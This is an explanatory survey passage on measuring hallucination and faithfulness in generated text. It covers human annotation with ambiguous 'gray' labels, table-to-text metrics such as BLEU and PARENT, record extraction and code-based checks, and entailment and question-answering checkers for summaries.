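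The annotators were two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI. They had to cite a reliable web page to label a sentence out-dependent, and give evidence from the document to label it unfaithful. A second annotator reviewed each label. Five language models then rechecked the sentences outside the gray categories, and the annotators reexamined any sentence that a model labeled differently.

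VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. About three quarters of the sentences were supported, and about 15% were contradicting or fabricated, most of them fabricated. Another 8% to 9% were out-dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The share of contradicting or fabricated sentences varied widely among the models, all from 2025 or earlier. It was about 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

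GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the most sentences in the gray zone (out-dependent or ambiguous), at 16% each. GPT-5's error rate is 6% if gray sentences are counted as acceptable and 22% if they are counted as errors. If errors were independent, a five-sentence summary would have a 27% chance of containing at least one error at the lower rate and a 71% chance at the higher. Independence may be a reasonable approximation here, because Ding and colleagues found that whether one sentence was unfaithful did little to predict whether the next would be. This is also evidence against the idea that early errors lead to later ones, at least in summaries this short.

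### Telling mistakes from real ambiguity

When annotators disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the text may allow both answers, and the vote count does not show which. Ding and colleagues reexamined labels from FaithBench, an earlier collection of annotated summaries that also supplied VeriGray's documents. FaithBench's annotators could label dubious content "benign" or "questionable".

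One of its articles describes a day of golf on which players hit five holes-in-one, equaling a record from 2002. A summary credits Camilo Villegas with tying the record by hitting two, which is wrong because the record was for the day's total. Of the four annotators who judged the sentence, two called it questionable and one called it benign, apparently because they had misread the article.

In another case, an article mentions an explosion at a plant in July 2013, and a summary describes it as the plant's most recent. Two of three annotators called the summary sentence questionable. They had better reason to do so here, because the article doesn't make clear whether there was a later one.

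Annotators can all overlook a summary's dependence on outside knowledge. In one example, every annotator accepted a summary that described an article as being about the 2014 Booker Prize shortlist. The article says only that it was the prize's 46th year, so a reader has to know or look up which year that was.

Ding and colleagues' labels are also debatable. In one article, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changes this to Syrian airspace. Ding and colleagues label the summary ambiguous because of the word "its". But the article then contrasts Turkey's account with Russia's claim that the jet was in Syrian airspace, so "its" almost certainly means Turkey's, and the summary is wrong.

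A practical way to tell whether annotators disagree because of a mistake or real ambiguity is to have them cite their evidence and show it to each other. Annotators who missed or misread a line in the article will usually change their label. If they understand each other's evidence and still disagree, the case is probably ambiguous. Thomson and Reiter wanted their annotators to discuss difficult cases, but found this hard to arrange on Mechanical Turk.

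Majority voting works well for oversights, because two people who found an error outvote the one who missed it. It works less well for ambiguity, where it records the most common assumption as fact. If most annotators happen to follow golf, the sentence about Nicklaus is labelled supported, and a different team could reverse the result.

Researchers can remove some ambiguity by deciding in advance, for example, whether a surname alone is enough to identify a person, but such rules only help if annotators consult them. Thomson and Reiter tried a glossary for disputed words such as "frontcourt", but dropped it because annotators who thought they knew a word did not always look it up.

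Where no rule settles the matter, the labels should show the disagreement. Rashkin and colleagues suggest separating unanimous cases from split ones, which is possible with five annotators per text. Ding and colleagues leave out gray sentences when they test whether checkers can tell faithful sentences from unfaithful ones, so that a checker isn't penalized for an answer a reasonable person might give. For a system's own error rate, it is better to report the rate both with and without gray sentences. GPT-5 wrote more than twice as many gray sentences as unfaithful ones, so leaving them out would hide most of what a strict reader would object to.

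## Automatic metrics for text generated from tables

Having three people annotate one basketball report costs about US$30, too much for a developer who wants to compare dozens of versions of a system. Automatic metrics are much cheaper. Some compare the text with a reference, or with a reference and the table together. Others extract the facts from the text and look them up, or compute from the table what the text asserts. (Entailment models can also check a table, once a program has turned it into text.)

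### Why overlap with a reference misleads

The WikiBio reference for Michael Dahlquist describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, which his infobox does not mention. Dhingra and colleagues scored three alternative sentences against it. All three begin with his name and dates followed by "was a drummer", as the reference does, and differ only in what comes next:

| Words after "was a drummer" | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
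|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (none) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The first sentence is false, and the third is supported because the infobox lists Seattle, Washington, as his birthplace. BLEU still ranks the false sentence highest, and ROUGE ranks the supported one lowest.

We can see why by counting words from "was" onward and ignoring punctuation. The Grateful Dead sentence has nine words, six of which (was, a, drummer, in, the, band) are in the reference. The Seattle sentence has six, four of which (was, a, drummer, Seattle) are in the reference. Precision is 0.67 for both, and "Washington" counts against the true sentence as much as "California" counts against the false one. On pairs of words, the false sentence scores higher, matching four of eight while the true sentence matches two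 of five, because "drummer in the" copies the reference's phrasing.

When Dhingra and colleagues kept only the WikiBio examples whose references contained only information from the table, BLEU became worse at comparing similar systems. Those references tend to leave out much of the table, so BLEU penalizes a system that correctly includes more of it.

The same problem appears on ToTTo, whose annotators removed unsupported phrases from the references. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. With no examples in its prompt, LLaDA scored 11.3 on BLEU, and its sentences had an average score of 0.78 from an entailment model that compared them with the table. With five examples, BLEU rose to 22.0 and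 entailment fell to 0.52. The examples seem to have taught LLaDA the style of ToTTo sentences without making its output more faithful.

With one example in the prompt, fine-tuning LLaDA on ToTTo raised BLEU further, to 24.2, but lowered entailment from 0.63 to 0.36. Some of these drops may reflect wording that moved away from the table's own. However, when Merimi and colleagues labeled 30 outputs from each version by hand, they judged 14 of the original model's sentences faithful but only 8 of the fine-tuned model's. The samples are small, but the original model did better in them, as it did on entailment but not on BLEU.

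### How PARENT uses the table

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) for datasets like WikiBio, where most references contain information that is not in the table. It credits generated text for words that come from the table and ignores parts of the reference that do not.

The first step is to estimate the probability *w*(*g*) that an n-gram *g* is correct given the table. The simpler of two versions uses the share of its *n* words that occur anywhere in the table, including the names of rows and columns:

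*w*(*g*) = (number of words in *g* that occur in the table) / *n*

For Dahlquist's infobox, *w* is 1 for "Seattle Washington", 0.5 for "from Seattle" and 0 for "Grateful Dead". The other version uses pairs of tables and references to learn how often each word accompanies each table entry. It can learn, for example, that "percussionist" often accompanies "drums". It scores each word by the entry that best supports it, then takes the geometric mean of these scores over the words of *g*.

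Precision then gives an n-gram full credit if it is in the reference and partial credit, *w*(*g*), if it is not. Let #(*g*) be the number of times *g* occurs in the generated text, and *r*(*g*) the share of those occurrences that the reference matches. For n-grams of length *n*, the entailed precision is

*P*ₙ = Σ #(*g*) × [*r*(*g*) + (1 − *r*(*g*)) × *w*(*g*)] / Σ #(*g*)

where both sums run over the n-grams of the generated text. The overall precision *P* is the geometric mean of *P*₁ to *P*₄.

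In the Grateful Dead sentence, the three words missing from the reference are also missing from the table, so *P*₁ is still 6/9, or 0.67. In the Seattle sentence, "Washington" now counts because it is in the table. "From" is the only word that doesn't count, so *P*₁ rises to 5/6, or 0.83. For pairs of words, the scores are 0.50 and 0.80, respectively.

Precision alone would favor saying very little. "Was a drummer" scores 1.00 because all three words are in the reference. PARENT therefore measures recall in two ways. Recall against the reference weights each n-gram by *w*(*g*), so that a text loses nothing by leaving out "Silkworm":

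*R*ₙ(reference) = Σ *m*(*g*) × *w*(*g*) / Σ *c*(*g*) × *w*(*g*)

Here *c*(*g*) is the number of times *g* occurs in the reference, and *m*(*g*) is the number of those occurrences that the generated text matches. A geometric mean again combines the scores for the four lengths. Of the reference's words from "was" onward, only "drummer" and "Seattle" are in the infobox. The Seattle sentence contains both and scores 1.00, while the other two each contain one and score 0.50.

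Recall against the table is the average share of each record that the text conveys. For *K* records,

*R*(table) = (1/*K*) Σ LCS(*r*ₖ, *y*) / |*r*ₖ|

where |*r*ₖ| is the number of words in the *k*th record's value. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that the value and the text share, as in ROUGE-L. Dahlquist's infobox has six rows. If we treat each as a record, the Seattle sentence conveys all of his name, his birth details and his occupation, plus three of the seven words about his death. It conveys nothing from the other two rows, so its recall is 0.57. The other two sentences leave out his birthplace and score 0.50.

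A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two kinds of recall, and the final score is the usual F1:

*R* = *R*(reference)^(1−λ) × *R*(table)^λ

PARENT = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Because the two kinds of recall are multiplied, a system that copies the table without forming sentences gets a low score. A researcher who has human judgments can tune λ to match them. Otherwise, 1 − λ is set to the reference's own recall against the table, so a reference that covers most of the table has more influence. The Dahlquist reference conveys about 54% of the infobox, so λ is 0.46. (The average for WikiBio is 0.6.)

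Using single words only, the three sentences score as follows:

| Ending of the sentence | Plain precision | Entailed precision | Recall, reference | Recall, table | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful Dead | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "was a drummer" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Seattle, Washington | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The published PARENT scores are in the same order but closer together, because they also include the name and dates, which all three sentences share.

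PARENT replaces zeros with 0.00001 because a single zero would make a geometric mean zero. If a table has several references, PARENT scores the text against each and keeps the highest score.

### How well PARENT agrees with people

Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 comparisons between pairs of sentences for 1,100 WikiBio tables, from about 500 crowd workers. The workers weighed naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together. The researchers correlated the human scores from these comparisons with the automatic scores, both for four very different systems and for 13 settings of a single system:

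| Metric | Four different systems | 13 settings of one system | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU with the table as an extra reference | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| Records extracted from the text (F1) | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| PARENT, word-overlap version | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

The negative figure means that a developer who used ROUGE to choose among the 13 settings would have tended to pick worse ones. PARENT's average correlation depends heavily on the metric's use of the table. It fell to 0.168 without *w*(*g*) and to 0.328 without recall against the table.

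A correlation across four systems is weak evidence, since one system can change it greatly. The human scores also do not measure faithfulness alone, so PARENT may correlate with them partly because it scores informative sentences higher, which workers also liked.

On individual pairs of sentences, PARENT agreed with the worker's choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Only one worker judged each pair, so even a perfect metric would have fallen well short of 100%. A metric with weak agreement on pairs can still rank systems well. If it scored the better system's sentence higher for 60% of 1,100 tables, that system would win 660 to 440, a margin that chance would almost never produce. PARENT is therefore reasonable for comparing systems but poor for deciding whether a particular sentence is faithful.

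PARENT's advantage over BLEU is smaller when people write the references specifically for the data. On WebNLG, a dataset of short descriptions of one to five facts, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.846 for the co-occurrence version of PARENT and 0.815 for BLEU. The gap was wider for ratings of whether the text agreed with the data, where the correlations were 0.877 and 0.775.

### Errors that PARENT misses

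The word-overlap version only checks whether words occur somewhere in the table. Dahlquist died in Skokie, Illinois, so "was a drummer from Skokie, Illinois" uses the value from the row for his place of death in a claim about where he was from. This sentence and the Seattle sentence have the same entailed precision for n-grams of every length. They differ only in recall, mainly because the reference happens to mention Seattle.

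PARENT can penalize swapped values even less than plain overlap does. Suppose the reference is "Houston beat Denver 108–96" and the generated text is "Denver beat Houston 108–96", with 108 and 96 counted as separate words. Only one of the generated sentence's four word pairs appears in the reference, so its plain precision on pairs is 0.25. Its entailed precision is 0.75, because PARENT also gives credit for words found in the table, and the box score contains both team names and both scores.

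Facts computed from the table cause errors, with true ones scored too low and false ones too high. Houston won by 12 points, but no cell contains the number 12, so the word-overlap version gives it no credit. "Houston won by 18" is false, but "18" gets full credit because Houston had 18 wins. Paraphrases also lose credit, so calling Dahlquist a percussionist lowers the score as much as an unsupported word would. The co-occurrence version can recognize some paraphrases, but neither version checks how the words relate to one another.

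Another weakness is that the metric gives full credit for anything in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues argue that a system is very unlikely to produce the same unsupported detail as the reference, and they are surely right about a name like Silkworm. Their argument is weaker for details that many references add, such as a common nationality. A system that has learned to call every football player American gets credit each time the reference does the same.

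### Extracting records from the text

A metric can test relations between words by first turning the text back into table entries. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) introduced this approach in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, together with the RotoWire basketball dataset. They reasoned that extracting facts from a report is much easier than writing an accurate one.

Each fact is a record with an entity, a value and a type, such as (Houston Rockets, 108, points). A program lists every pair of an entity and a value in each sentence. A classifier predicts each pair's type, or that the entity and value are unrelated. The program then looks up each predicted record in the box score.

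The classifier learns from the journalists' reports, without any human labels. If a report mentions a player and a number that match a cell for that player, the cell supplies the type. Some pairs match several cells. Rodney McGruder had five assists and five rebounds in one game, so the pair (McGruder, 5) could be either. Training therefore maximizes the total probability of all the matching types, by minimizing

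*L* = −Σ log Σₜ *p*(*t* | *e*, *m*)

where the outer sum runs over pairs of an entity *e* and a value *m*, and the inner sum runs over the types *t* that match the pair.

Let *E*(*y*) be the set of records extracted from the generated text, *E*(ref) the set extracted from the reference, and *S* the set of records in the table. The approach gives three measures:

- **Relation generation:** the share of extracted records that are in the table, |*E*(*y*) ∩ *S*| / |*E*(*y*)|, along with their number.
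- **Content selection:** the precision and recall of *E*(*y*) against *E*(ref).
- **Content ordering:** how closely the order of the records matches their order in the reference.

Only relation generation measures faithfulness. The other two measure how closely the system's choices match the journalist's.

The measure detects errors that BLEU misses. Wiseman and colleagues compared their neural systems with a simple program that inserts numbers from the box score into fixed sentences. The program had a BLEU score of only 6.9, but 99% of the records extracted from its text were correct. The best neural system had a BLEU score of 14.5, but only 71% of its extracted records were correct.

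The method misses some false claims in the reports that scored 99%. Every report from the fixed-sentence program ends by saying that one team will next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other will next play the Bulls away. These claims are almost always false, but they do not affect the score because the extractor has no record type for the next game.

Wiseman and colleagues also asked people to count the supported and contradicted facts in individual sentences. For four neural systems, 48%, 58%, 61% and 69% of the extracted records were correct. The shares of supported facts, calculated from the raters' average counts, were fairly close at 42%, 56%, 68% and 67%. For the journalists' reports, however, the extractor's figure was 92% and the raters' was 74%. The raters may have counted some facts as contradicted because checking them required arithmetic or information from outside the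 table.

### How extraction errors affect the score

Wiseman and colleagues' extractor predicted types with over 90% accuracy, but it found only about 60% of the facts it should have found. Wrong types and missed facts affect the score differently.

If the extractor identifies the right pair but assigns the wrong type, a true statement counts as an error, so a faithful report would score below 100%. Such extractor errors probably explain part of the 8% of records in the journalists' reports that did not match, but journalists also make mistakes, and the score does not distinguish their errors from the extractor's.

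Missed facts do less harm if the extractor misses true and false ones equally often. Suppose a share *c* of the facts in a text is correct, and the extractor finds correct facts at a rate of *a* and false ones at a rate of *b*. Ignoring wrong types, the measured precision is

*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

If 70% of the facts in a text are correct and the extractor finds 60% of both the correct and the false facts, the score is an accurate 70%. If it still finds 60% of the correct facts but only 30% of the false ones, the score rises to 82%. Reiter and co-authors point out that the extractor may fail to recognize hallucinations because it learns only from facts that match the data.

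Thomson and Reiter compared an extractor with their human annotations of 21 basketball reports, using a version extended to cover days of the week and upcoming opponents. It found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors. Because it cannot detect some kinds of error, it found about a quarter of all 418 errors. Its flags were correct 57% of the time for numbers and 76% of the time for names.

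The extractor missed many facts that were not in the same form as the data. It could not check whether a player had a "double-double" (at least ten in exactly two of five statistics, such as points and rebounds). It also missed a false claim that the Toronto Raptors had outscored the Miami Heat 64–52 in the first half, because the data listed points by quarter. Another report credited a Heat player with 37 points over two games when he had 33, which the extractor could not check because it had no data about the earlier game.

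Because of these gaps, published scores could exceed 90% even though readers found many mistakes in the reports. The most accurate of the three systems that Thomson and Reiter examined still averaged 15 errors per report.

Extraction is even harder when tables differ in structure. For WikiBio, Dhingra and colleagues trained a network to rebuild a person's infobox from the text, but its F1 score was only 35.1%. Metrics based on this extractor still ranked systems nearly as well as PARENT did, presumably because its mistakes affected all the systems in similar ways and averaged out. Averaging would not help a developer find which sentence is wrong.

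### Automatic checkers in the basketball shared task

Thomson and Reiter tested cheaper alternatives to their protocol in a competition called the accuracy shared task. Teams received 60 annotated basketball reports for training and had to find the errors in 30 more, in which human annotators had marked 622.

*Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy* (Reiter and Thomson, 2020) explains the scoring with an example. Annotators mark three errors in two sentences: "Miami Heat" and "Thursday" as name errors, and "game-high" as a word error. A checker flags all three but labels "game-high" a number error, and it also flags the correct name "Jamal Murray". In the overall scores, a flag counts as correct if it overlaps a real error, even if the category is wrong, so recall is 3/3 and precision is 3/4. In the scores for each category, "game-high" counts as a missed word error.

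There were three fully automatic entries. A fourth team, from Laval University, had a program highlight possible errors for one human annotator to review, and the organizers also scored the program's highlights alone. Thomson and Reiter report these results, with recall before precision:

| Entry | Names | Numbers | Other wrong words | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.69 / 0.76 |
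| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 0.36 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Laval, program only | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.44 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.33 |
| Eurecom | 0 / – | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.31 |
| Laval, program and annotator | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.88 |

No automatic entry found any context errors, such as wording that implies Isaiah Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Laval's annotator found 75% of them, but only 40% of the annotator's flags in that category were correct.

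The Eurecom entry is the purest example of checking by query. *Automatic verification of data summaries* (Rezgui, Saeed and Papotti, 2021) treats a report as a series of numerical claims. The program finds a claim such as "18 points", identifies whose points they are, and queries the game data. A correct query gives a reliable answer, but the entry found only 8% of all errors, which suggests that the hard part is turning a sentence into the right query.

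The best automatic entry reversed the direction and turned the data into sentences. Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, describe three steps:

1. Rules write out every fact in the box score, along with 85 facts derived from it, such as who won the first half and whether a player had a double-double.
2. A similarity model selects the 40 generated sentences closest in meaning to the sentence under test.
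3. A language model, RoBERTa, reads the selected facts and labels each wrong word in the sentence by type of error.

In one example, a report says that DeMarre Carroll had 14 points, five rebounds, one assist and one steal. According to the generated facts, Carroll did not play, and Patrick Patterson had the same points, rebounds and assists but no steals. The checker marks Carroll's name and the number of steals, the smallest set of corrections that would make the sentence match the facts.

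Kasner and colleagues' checker needed the 60 annotated reports to perform well. They also trained it on artificial errors, which they made by changing names and numbers in journalists' reports. In cross-validation, a checker trained only on artificial errors reached an F1 score of at most 0.39, compared with 0.65 for the best one trained on both artificial errors and annotated reports. Their checker processes one sentence at a time, which is one reason it cannot find context errors.

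All the automatic entries missed the same 84 errors. Only 27 of these were simple, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Another 26 were in comparisons of two teams, such as the statement that the Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Fourteen involved phrases such as "the only other Net to reach double figures", which require checking every player on the team and everyone the report has already mentioned. Eleven depended on data from other games, and six misdescribed a group of players.

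These checkers would probably have much lower precision on texts from better systems. The test reports had about 21 errors each. The best automatic entry raised an average of about 19 flags per report, of which about 14 were right and nearly 5 were wrong. If a newer system made only one error per report and the checker raised the same number of false alarms, only about 13% of its flags would be correct. Some false alarms might disappear along with the errors around them, but a checker still needs testing on texts about as accurate as those it will check.

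### Running code on the table

Handwritten checks work only in narrow domains, as *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) notes about the script for the E2E restaurant dataset. Language models can now write a separate program to check each claim, so researchers no longer have to anticipate every kind of fact.

Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested the approach on statements with words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". These words have exact truth conditions. Let *A* be the rows that a statement is about and *B* the rows with the property it mentions:

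- "All *A* are *B*" is true if every row in *A* is also in *B*.
- "Some *A* are *B*" is true if at least one row is in both.
- "No *A* are *B*" is true if no row is in both.
- "Most *A* are *B*" is true if |*A* ∩ *B*| > ½|*A*|.

In an extract from one table, three of five patients are over 60, and two of those three do not smoke. The sentence "Most patients over 60 are non-smokers" is true of these rows, but replacing "most" with "all" makes it false. Every word and number in both versions could come from the table, so word overlap would give little basis for scoring one above the other.

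The experiment used 100 synthetic tables, each with 15 rows and five to ten columns. Four open-weight models each wrote 20 statements about every table. Each model then wrote a short Python function to test each of its own statements. It was given the statements and column names but not the cells, so it had to write a general test instead of relying on particular values. The functions then ran on the full table.

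A statement can use the right words and still be false. All the statements from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, referred only to things in the table, but just 49% of them were true according to the programs, compared with 94% for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B.

Eida and colleagues checked the programs by judging the statements for 30 tables per model themselves. Overall, they agreed with the programs on 91.2% of statements. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the program had rejected a true statement, and in the other 39 it had accepted a false one. Their percentages, with 600 statements per model, imply the following counts:

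| Model | False statements, according to people | Flagged by the program | Flagged correctly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 262 | 320 | 230 | 88% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 148 | 190 | 144 | 97% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46 | 66 | 44 | 96% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21 | 34 | 20 | 95% | 59% |

GPT-OSS-120B had 97.5% agreement, but 14 of its 34 flags were false alarms. Most of its statements were true, so even a few mistaken rejections made up a large share of its flags. Running code was very good at catching false statements here, but a person would still need to review the flagged statements.

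Some false alarms came from programs that treated "most" as "all" and rejected a statement because of a single exception. Others came from programs that rejected "*X* or *Y*" when only one of the two was false. In at least eight cases, a program reported no violations but still returned "false". Stronger models should make fewer of these programming mistakes and so raise fewer false alarms.

This was also an easy setting. The tables were small and clean, and the statements came one at a time, in a form that suits code. A basketball report would first need to be split into claims, with each "he" replaced by a name. Someone would also have to define vague words, such as a "strong" first half, before a program could test them. Some tables dropped out because a model failed to produce usable statements or programs, leaving between 78 and 95 per model.

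### Which errors each method can detect

The methods differ mainly in whether they check words, relations between a value and its owner, or the result of a calculation:

| Error | BLEU and ROUGE | PARENT | Extracted records | Queries and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name found nowhere in the table (Grateful Dead) | Not reliably, since supported additions also lose credit | Usually, unless the reference contains the same name | Only if the extractor covers that type of fact | Only if the checker counts missing data as an error |
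| A value given to the wrong player or row | Not reliably | Rarely | Yes, if the extractor reads the sentence correctly | Yes, if the query is right |
| A wrong total, ranking or "most" | Not reliably | Not reliably | Only if the table lists the result | Yes, if the program is right |
| A true statement that misleads in context | No | No | No | Only if the claim under test includes what the context implies |

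The first row matters most for invented details such as a team's next opponent. A query for that opponent returns nothing, which should count as an error under the "not in the data" standard. But a query can also return nothing because the program searched the wrong column or used a different spelling of a name, so a developer who counts every empty result as an error will also flag some supported claims.

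## Automatic checks of text against a document

A program can look up a score in a table, but a document has no cells to query. To check a summary, the program has to judge from the wording whether one passage supports another. Most checkers do this by estimating entailment, by asking questions, by verifying claims one at a time, or by prompting a language model to act as a judge. A short example shows how each approach works. Suppose a news report has three sentences:

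1. Houston beat Denver 108–96 on Friday.
2. Denver had led by five points at halftime.
3. Denver will host San Antonio on Sunday.

A system summarizes it as "Houston beat Denver. Houston will host San Antonio on Sunday." The report supports the claim about the result. The claim about Sunday gives Denver's next game to Houston, which is an intrinsic hallucination. (All probabilities for this example are invented.)

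### Entailment between pairs of sentences

The simplest check gives an entailment model the whole document as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. Early attempts failed. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 test in which off-the-shelf models trained on pairs of single sentences distinguished consistent from inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

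In one of Laban and colleagues' examples, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. When they compared the texts sentence by sentence, the highest entailment probability for that sentence was 0.04.

SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. The results fill a matrix with one row for each document sentence and one column for each summary sentence. For the Houston example it might look like this:

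| Sentence in the report | "Houston beat Denver." | "Houston will host San Antonio on Sunday." |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Houston beat Denver | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 2. Denver led at halftime | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3. Denver will host San Antonio | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, which is the best support the document offers for that summary sentence. It then averages these values over the *N* summary sentences:

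score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

Here *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*. The column maximums are 0.98 and 0.04, so the summary's score is their average, 0.51. The 0.04 identifies the false sentence, but averaging partly hides it. A summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would score 0.89.

A single high value can also be a mistake by the entailment model. The other version of SummaC counts how many values in each column fall into each of 50 equal ranges, then uses a small set of learned weights to turn the counts into a score. With only five ranges, the counts for the two columns above would be 2, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, 0, 0, 0, 0. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 summaries, some of which a program had altered to introduce errors.

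They tested both versions on six sets of annotated news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it flags, so guessing scores 50%. The version with learned weights reached 74.4%, the simpler one 72.1%, and the best earlier method 69.4%.

Splitting the texts was only part of the reason for the improvement. An entailment model trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, scored 56.4% when comparing whole texts and 70.3% when comparing sentences. When the training data also included VitaminC, a collection of near-identical examples whose correct labels can differ, the simpler version scored 72.1% either way. The poor results on whole documents seem to be due as much to the training data as to the length of the input.

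Comparing single sentences also causes errors. Suppose the summary said that Houston came from behind to beat Denver. Sentences 1 and 2 together confirm this, but neither entails it alone, so every value in the column could be low. Laban and colleagues tried splitting the document into blocks of two sentences, which raised the best score only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Their blocks did not overlap, so sentences 2 and 3 would never have been in the same block.

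Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, compare each claim with passages of several sizes. They use the whole document, then its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, which makes at most 31 passages. They also take contradiction into account:

score(*c*) = maxₖ *P*(entailment | *k*, *c*) − maxₖ *P*(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

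Here *c* is a claim and *k* a passage, and the two maximums may come from different passages. If sentence 3 contradicts the claim about Houston's next game with a probability of 0.90, the claim scores 0.04 − 0.90 = −0.86. A claim that the document never mentions scores close to zero. If any claim scores zero or less, the method flags the whole text. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores, which gives low scores more influence than an ordinary average does. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the ordinary average is 0.5.

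Flagging a text if any of its claims is rejected ensures that supported claims can't make up for an unsupported one, but it also causes false alarms. For example, the sentence "Denver had led by five points at halftime", read alone, looks like evidence against a Houston win. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will flag about 40% of faithful texts with ten claims. The limit of 31 passages reduces computation, but the smallest passage from a 160-page report is still ten pages long.

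Oukelmoun and colleagues ran their method with small language models on ordinary graphics cards, and it beat other approaches that use similar computing resources on three of four benchmarks. They have not yet compared it with the small verifiers that others have trained for this task.

### Questions about the summary, answered from the source

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, start from the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. A typical checker of this kind works in five steps:

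1. It selects names and noun phrases from the summary as expected answers.
2. A model writes a question for each of them, using the summary as context.
3. The checker discards any question that a question-answering model can't answer correctly from the summary itself.
4. The same model answers the remaining questions from the source.
5. The checker compares each answer with the expected one and averages the results.

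For the Houston summary, the questions might be:

| Expected answer | Question | Answer from the report | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Who beat Denver? | Houston | 1 |
| Denver | Whom did Houston beat? | Denver | 1 |
| Houston | Who will host San Antonio on Sunday? | Denver | 0 |
| San Antonio | Whom will Houston host on Sunday? | None | 0 |
| Sunday | When will Houston host San Antonio? | None | 0 |

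The summary scores 2/5, or 0.4. The low score is right, but the checker flags three phrases when only "Houston" is wrong. The last two questions contain the summary's mistake, so the report contains no answers to them.

*QuestEval* (2021), which describes another metric of this type, calls it crucial that the answering model can label a question as unanswerable. A model that always had to answer would probably return "San Antonio" and "Sunday", and the faulty summary would score 0.8.

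Errors in the separate steps add up. Suppose writing the question, answering it and comparing the answers each succeed 95% of the time, independently. The result for one phrase is then right about 86% of the time, and the results for five phrases are all right only 46% of the time.

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, measured how much each step matters by changing one at a time. Their best combination had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on validation data. Using a different model to write the questions lowered this to as little as 67.0%, and requiring answers to match word for word lowered it to 68.4%. Asking only about named entities gave 66.4%, since the average summary had just three. Changing the answering model changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

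The best question writer produced long questions of about 17 tokens that copied most of their words from the summary. This helped the checker judge summaries, but long questions also copy more of the summary's errors. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, examined what QAFactEval asked about one set of unfaithful XSum summaries and found that 93% of its questions repeated an unsupported addition. In CNN/DailyMail summaries, it correctly accepted 93% of supported phrases when the question contained no copied error, but only 65% when it contained an addition. (On that set of XSum summaries the difference was under two points, but on another it was about 22.)

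A much cruder method located errors better than the question-answering checkers on all three datasets. It flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun that does not occur in the source. This is still a weak check, since it would flag nothing in the Houston summary, whose nouns all occur in the report.

Shorter questions repeat fewer of a summary's errors but can be too vague. For example, one summary correctly mentioned heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, but a model asked "Where was there heavy rain?" could reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", which the article also mentions. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of various lengths for 150 summaries, but no length located errors better than automatically generated questions did. About a quarter of the unsupported words were outside names and noun phrases, so no question covered them.

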